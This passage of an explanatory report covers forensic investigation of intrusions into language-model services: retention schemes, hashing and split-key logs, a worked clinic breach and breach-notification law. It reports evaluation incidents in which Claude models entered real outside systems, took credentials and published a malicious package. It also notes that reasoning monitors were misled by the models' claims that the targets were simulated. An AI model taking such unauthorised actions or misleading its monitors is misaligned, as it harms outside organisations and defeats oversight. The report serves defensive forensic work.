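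With EFS, customers can store prompts and answers in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that when these systems find a suspicious pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

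| Arrangement | Where the text is afterwards | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR | Nowhere at OpenAI, except flagged images | Flagged images |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | A safety signal without the text |
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Nowhere at Anthropic, unless flagged | Classifier results |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google if the customer uses their clouds | The text, if there is a reason to open it |
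| Anthropic, EFS with all options on | The customer's cloud storage | No text, only what the customer reports |

Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS, so an investigator needs to know which ones the customer had turned on. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so one customer might have a year of transcripts and another only a few weeks.

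Help Net Security points out that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the monitoring window. An intruder who spreads requests over a longer period might avoid an alert, but the transcripts could still reveal the pattern if the customer keeps them for longer than the window.

When customers store the logs, someone who steals an administrator's cloud credentials may be able to query the model and delete the transcripts from the same account. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping the transcripts in a separate account that the model's users cannot reach. If the breach came through a contractor's access, as in the Mythos incident, the contractor may also hold the best evidence of its own failure.

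An attack spread across several customers is harder to reconstruct. If an intruder steals credentials from ten banks and splits a dangerous question among them, each bank can read only its own part. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes comparing activity across accounts but does not specify whether those accounts can belong to different customers.

Anthropic could still use billing and account records to link the ten accounts and calculate a combined token-count ceiling. To find out what the answers contained, it would have to ask all ten banks. If the banks used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, so Anthropic would need the provider's help too.

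### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted users' conversations as evidence of whether ChatGPT repeated its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under the order ended on 26 September 2025.

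The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later objected to handing over the whole sample, arguing that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. That would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026.

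A random sample of conversations is good evidence of how often a model does something. If a reliable search of 20 million conversations found no copied articles, the true rate would be below about one in 6.7 million, with 95% confidence. But a random sample is poor evidence about one intruder, because it can easily miss all of their conversations. If a service keeps one conversation in 1,000 at random and an intruder had 500, the chance that the sample contains none of them is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%.

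Removing identifying details from logs also makes an investigator's work harder. Without account names, the investigator can't easily tell which conversations belong to the same person. If the intruder extracted someone's phone number, the software that removes personal details may delete the evidence.

### European logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, requires otherwise.

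An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Act will be of limited help to investigators. Its six-month minimum applies only to high-risk systems, and most general office assistants are not high-risk. A high-risk system's logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act does not generally require full prompts and answers. A bank could therefore keep a lawful log that shows when its assistant assessed an applicant but not which passages the model processed.

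### When the log leaks

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that offers models from several companies, had left 17.6 million files in publicly accessible cloud storage. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Each log could contain the user's prompts, the answers, the model's name, times and token costs. Some also contained home addresses and dates of birth. More than 26,000 ZIP archives held further conversation data, including attached files.

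These are many of the fields an investigator needs. 302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files, but only a complete record of who accessed the storage could rule that out.

The exposure also shows a limit of ZDR. 302.ai passes requests to models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, so even if the providers of those models had deleted every prompt immediately, 302.ai would still have had its own copies. A customer that wants its data deleted has to check every company between its staff and the model. When the provider has no log, an investigator can ask those same companies whether they kept one.

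Deleting old entries limits how much a leak can expose. If a service logs a million conversations a day, a single leak can expose 30 million of them if it keeps logs for 30 days, or 730 million if it keeps them for two years.

### Keeping only part of the record

A service can delete the text and keep only *metadata*, such as times, token counts and the identifiers of retrieved documents. This still supports upper bounds based on token counts, document identifiers or the settings of any privacy noise, but it gives no lower bound on what the answers disclosed. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a list of the files a lawyer opened may reveal the lawyer's clients.

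The service could also keep *hashes of text fragments*, though this proposal is untested for investigating language model intrusions. Before deleting an answer, the service hashes every run of ten words in it and stores the hashes. If the defender later suspects that an intruder obtained a contract, it hashes the contract in the same way and looks for matches. The service must also hash the prompts so that the defender can exclude text the intruder pasted in. The remaining matches give a lower bound on what the intruder received. If there are no matches, the answers contained no exact copy of ten or more consecutive words from the contract.

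Ordinary hashes would protect the text poorly. Suppose a thief steals the codes and guesses ten consecutive words, perhaps a standard greeting. The next fragment contains nine of those words and one new one. The thief can hash the fragment with each of 100,000 common words until a code matches, then repeat the process for the following word. Recovering a 750-word answer takes at most about 75 million hashes, which a laptop can compute in less than a minute. The service should therefore use a keyed hash, like the MAC in the previous section, and store the key separately from the codes.

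Storing every code also takes more space than storing the text. At eight bytes per code, a 750-word answer needs about 6 kilobytes, compared with 4 for the text. *Winnowing*, a method from 2003 for detecting copied documents, keeps only the smallest code in each group of 41 consecutive codes. A shared passage of 50 words contains 41 ten-word fragments, so the service always keeps at least one code from the passage. On average it keeps about one code in 21, or 280 bytes for the 750-word answer. It may miss copied passages shorter than 50 words.

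A *sketch* is a compact summary of data that can be used to answer certain questions about it. A *Bloom filter*, for example, is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each fragment of the model's answers, several hash functions map the fragment to positions in the row, and the service sets those bits to 1. To test a fragment later, the defender checks its positions. If any bit is 0, the fragment was definitely not in the answers. If all are 1, it probably was, but other fragments may have set the same bits.

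With about ten bits per fragment, the false-alarm rate is around 1%, and the filter for the 750-word answer takes less than a kilobyte. The filter gives a firm upper bound on exact copying of ten words or more. A single match is weak evidence of disclosure, but a long run of consecutive matches is strong evidence. The service would need a separate filter for each account, because a shared filter could not show who received the text. The filters need keyed hashes for the same reason as before. This use of Bloom filters is also untested.

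Anthropic already keeps similar records for its cache diagnostics feature, which briefly stores hashes and estimated token counts to compare one request with the next. Anthropic considers this compatible with zero data retention (ZDR). But neither hashes nor sketches can detect a paraphrased diagnosis, or a door code that an intruder found by repeatedly halving the range of possible codes.

A *sealed log* stores the whole transcript encrypted, and investigators open it only when they have a reason. Once opened, it supports the same upper and lower bounds as an ordinary log. Anthropic's 30-day rule works similarly, although Anthropic controls access. With customer-managed keys, the customer can destroy the key or refuse to open the log.

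Splitting the key would prevent any one party from deciding alone. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the service draws the line $y=7+3x$. It gives the provider the point (1, 10), the customer (2, 13) and an outside auditor (3, 16), then erases the key. Any two of them can draw the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One point isn't enough, because lines through it can cross the axis at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and remainder arithmetic so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

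If any two holders erase their shares of the key when the retention period ends, nobody can read the log again, even from a forgotten backup. Two holders could also erase their shares early to hide an incident, so the choice of auditor matters. The mathematics dates from 1979, but splitting keys this way for language model transcripts is an untested proposal.

| What the service keeps | Upper bound it supports | Lower bound it supports |
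|---|---|---|
| Token counts and document identifiers | Total information, and which files the answers could have passed on | None for the text |
| Keyed hashes of every ten-word fragment | Exact copying of ten words or more | Any matching fragment |
| Winnowed hashes | Exact copying of 50 words or more | Any matching fragment |
| Bloom filter | Exact copying of ten words or more | Long runs of matches, with a small chance of error |
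| Sealed full transcript | Everything a full log supports | Everything a full log supports |

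## A worked incident and the record of past reviews

This incident, including every number, is invented to show how the methods fit together. A company runs clinics in the United States and Ireland. Its AI assistant can search 12,000 client documents, mostly letters and insurance claims, each about a different client. The company built the assistant by fine-tuning a public model on 5,000 records of former clients. An intruder steals an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the service. Over nine days, the service receives 40,000 requests with that key and returns an average of 600 tokens for each.

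### From the stolen key to the bounds

The investigator first decides which requests to count. Of the 40,000 requests, 38,000 came from unfamiliar network addresses and 2,000 from the company's office, where a billing program uses the same key. The office requests are probably legitimate, but the intruder might have worked through an office computer. The investigator therefore counts all 40,000 towards the upper bounds and only the 38,000 towards the lower bounds. No other key shows traffic from the unfamiliar addresses.

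The log is nearly complete. Its sequence numbers have no gaps, and its final hash matches a copy on another machine. But the billing system charged for 24 million output tokens, and the logged answers contain only 23.76 million. The difference matches about 400 answers whose text the service lost in a two-hour storage fault on the sixth day. The prompts and retrieval records for those requests survive.

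According to the retrieval records, 3,040 different documents entered the model's context. The service also answered some requests from a cache, and the documents behind those answers bring the total to 3,100. The assistant has no other tools and saves no notes, and the training records cover only former clients. The answers, including the 400 that were lost, therefore cannot have passed on text from the other 8,900 documents. They could still reveal that the company had no record of a person. The intruder asked about 700 people by name, so the company has to assume that the intruder now knows which of them are clients.

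The investigator then searches the surviving answers for text and facts from the 3,100 documents. After removing coincidences and anything the intruder pasted in, matches remain for 1,150 documents. To see how much the search missed, reviewers check 300 of the other 1,950 by hand and find disclosed facts from 15, which raises the lower bound to 1,165. If that sample is typical, the search missed somewhere between 55 and 160 documents in all. The true number is probably around 1,250, but this is an estimate, not a bound.

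A similar search finds material from 27 of the 5,000 training records. The answers contain long passages copied from 12 of them. For the other 15, the answers contain a correct phone or policy number that the intruder had asked for by name. The answers also quote three sentences of the system prompt. The company assumes the intruder has the whole prompt and changes the password it contains.

With the same vocabulary as in the earlier example, the token-count ceiling is again 51 megabytes, which is too high to be much help. The answers could have held all the training records, which take up about 10 megabytes, or the 40-megabyte set of numbers by which fine-tuning changed the public model.

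The company added no calibrated noise during fine-tuning or to the answers, so no epsilon applies. The upper bound is therefore all 5,000 training records. If the company had fine-tuned with $\varepsilon=2$ and $\delta=0$ for each client, an intruder who began with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a client's record would have ended with a chance of at most 7.4 in a million.

To judge copying, the company trains one student model on the log and another on the same prompts with answers from a free model. On 1,000 insurance claims that are not in the log, the starting model handles 52% correctly, the student trained on the log 71%, and the other student 66%. Training on the log improved the first student by 19 percentage points, and about 5 of those depended on the company's model. Chance variation would typically account for about 2 points. As usual, this method gives no useful upper bound.

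Finally, 60 of the requests are about how to break into booking software that many hospitals use. The model wrote four attack programs in reply. A security expert runs them against an isolated copy of the software, and one works.

### The same incident without retrieval records

If the service had kept the prompts and answers but not the retrieval records, the upper bound would rise from 3,100 to 12,000 documents, because the stolen key could open every client document. Counting tokens wouldn't lower it, since 24 million tokens could hold 20,000 documents of 1,200 tokens each.

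The lower bound also falls without the retrieval records. Suppose three clients had a knee operation in May, and an answer mentions one such operation without naming the client. With the records, the investigator can see that only one of those clients' letters was in the context. Without them, the answer could have come from any of the three letters. In this incident, 145 documents drop out of the count for that reason, which leaves 1,020.

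| Secret | Lower bound | Upper bound | Range without retrieval records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 client documents | 1,165 | 3,100 | 1,020 to 12,000 |
| 5,000 training records | 27 | 5,000 | No change |
| System prompt | Three sentences | All of it | No change |
| The model's behaviour | 5 percentage points on the claims test | None | No change |
| Dangerous know-how | One working attack program | None | No change |

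The investigator could recreate the list by running the retrieval software again on the logged prompts. But this company rebuilds its search index every night and keeps no old copies, so the software may now pick different documents. The recreated list would help the company decide which files to check first, but it would not be an upper bound.

### What the intruder gained from dangerous answers

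The expert's test shows that the intruder received a working attack program, but it doesn't show how much the intruder gained from it. That depends on what the intruder could have done without the model, which can't be determined from the log. A professional might have written the same program in an afternoon, and a beginner might not know how to run it, so someone with intermediate skill could gain the most.

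Experts can at least estimate how useful the answers were likely to be. Suppose the 60 exchanges belong to 12 conversations. Three security experts, working separately, read each conversation as a whole, because harmless-looking answers may combine into something dangerous. They judge whether the advice is correct, whether it supplies steps that public manuals leave out, and how much time it would save a competent programmer. The investigator mixes in 12 comparison conversations whose answers come from public manuals and doesn't tell the experts which are which. If the experts rate the comparison conversations just as highly, they are probably reacting to the subject rather than to the help the model gave.

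A small trial would measure the benefit more directly. Suppose 20 programmers with the transcript and 20 without it try to break into an isolated copy of the booking software, and nine of the first group and four of the second succeed. A difference at least that large would arise about 18% of the time even if the transcript made no difference, so the trial would be inconclusive. A larger trial could show whether the transcript helps programmers like these, but not whether the intruder resembled them, understood the answers, or passed them to someone more skilled. Low grades therefore don't set an upper limit on what the intruder gained.

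Anthropic had a related problem with the incidents it disclosed in July, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The company first said the models appeared to have attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said. It had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A defender judging an intruder has much less evidence, because the log doesn't contain the intruder's reasoning and the defender can't rerun the intruder's decisions under different conditions.

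Long logs may need automated grading, but text in the logs can mislead the grader. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An intruder who presents an attack as coursework might fool an automated grader in the same way. It would probably be safer for the grader to judge the answers without seeing the intruder's explanations.

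### How complete real reviews have been

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the July review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found the three incidents, which occurred across six test runs. In the most serious one, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it published. Neither had noticed anything, and they might never have found out without the transcripts.

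Even a complete transcript may not identify everyone affected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the model did not reach those systems and had no information about them. An investigator who listed only the machines the model had connected to would have missed nearly all of them.

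Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside machine, collected credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The July report had dated the earliest incidents to April, but this one took place in January. Anyone who relied on the April date to decide which logs to keep could have deleted the evidence.

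The much wider search that followed found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the test may have been easier because the search's designers already knew what those incidents looked like.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first pass didn't flag could easily miss rare incidents. If reviewers read 30,000 of the roughly 472 million and found nothing, as many as one in 10,000 could still contain an incident, or about 47,000 transcripts. A better check would be to plant several hundred artificial incidents of different kinds and count how many the search finds. The clinic company could test its own search by planting paraphrased facts from client letters in a copy of the log.

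Anthropic's October statement on another intrusion was more specific than its April statement about Mythos Preview. Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Anthropic also listed what Cathedral had not reached, including customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code and model weights.

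Unlike the April statement, the October list is a claim about an upper bound. Its reliability depends on whether Anthropic's logs cover every route to those systems, and the vendors of the business software may hold part of that record. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, so it may well have missed the rest.

Anthropic also had a report from the intruders, which few victims get. Cathedral's draft mentions meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not truthfully disclosing everything it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Investigators can use an intruder's account as a list of things to check, but they have to confirm it against the logs.

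*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the same flaws. Neither this nor the April statement shows the maximum extent of what happened.

### What breach rules ask of the evidence

The clinic company has to decide whom to notify, and it can't legally wait for proof that the intruder read a particular file.

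Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, an organisation must presume that any access to unsecured patient information that the rules don't permit is a breach, unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies or it can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. It must consider at least four factors: what the information was and how easily it identifies people, who gained access to it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. If it can't show that the probability is low, it must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach.

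If all the clients were American, the company would clearly have to notify the clients in the 1,165 documents from which the intruder demonstrably received information. Another 1,935 documents entered the context but left no trace that the investigator could find. To argue that these stayed secret, the company could recompute the probability of each logged answer with each document removed in turn, and show that it barely changes.

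The former clients in the training data are a harder case, because the breach rule predates modern language models and doesn't mention memorisation. The search found material from 27 records, which doesn't show that the other 4,973 are safe. The company could calculate how likely the model was to produce passages from each record in reply to the logged prompts. Very low probabilities would support a claim of low risk, though they wouldn't rule out paraphrase.

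The GDPR also puts the burden on the organisation, though it has no identical presumption. Unauthorised access to personal data counts as a breach even if nobody can prove that the intruder copied anything. The organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless it can demonstrate that the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is likely to be high, it must generally tell the people concerned too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only when the risk is likely to be high, so an organisation should check which version is in force.

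Three days is too short for most of the analysis above, but the GDPR allows organisations to supply details in stages. If all the clients were in Ireland, the company could quickly report that the breach affected at most 3,100 client documents and that it was still checking the training records. It could add the results of the text search later. Reporting the lower bound first is riskier, because a later search may reveal more victims, as happened to Anthropic after July.

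Both deadlines still apply when logs are missing. Without the retrieval records, the company could notify all 12,000 clients, including the roughly three-quarters whose documents the model never read during the intrusion. If it notified fewer, it would have to explain to a regulator how it chose them.
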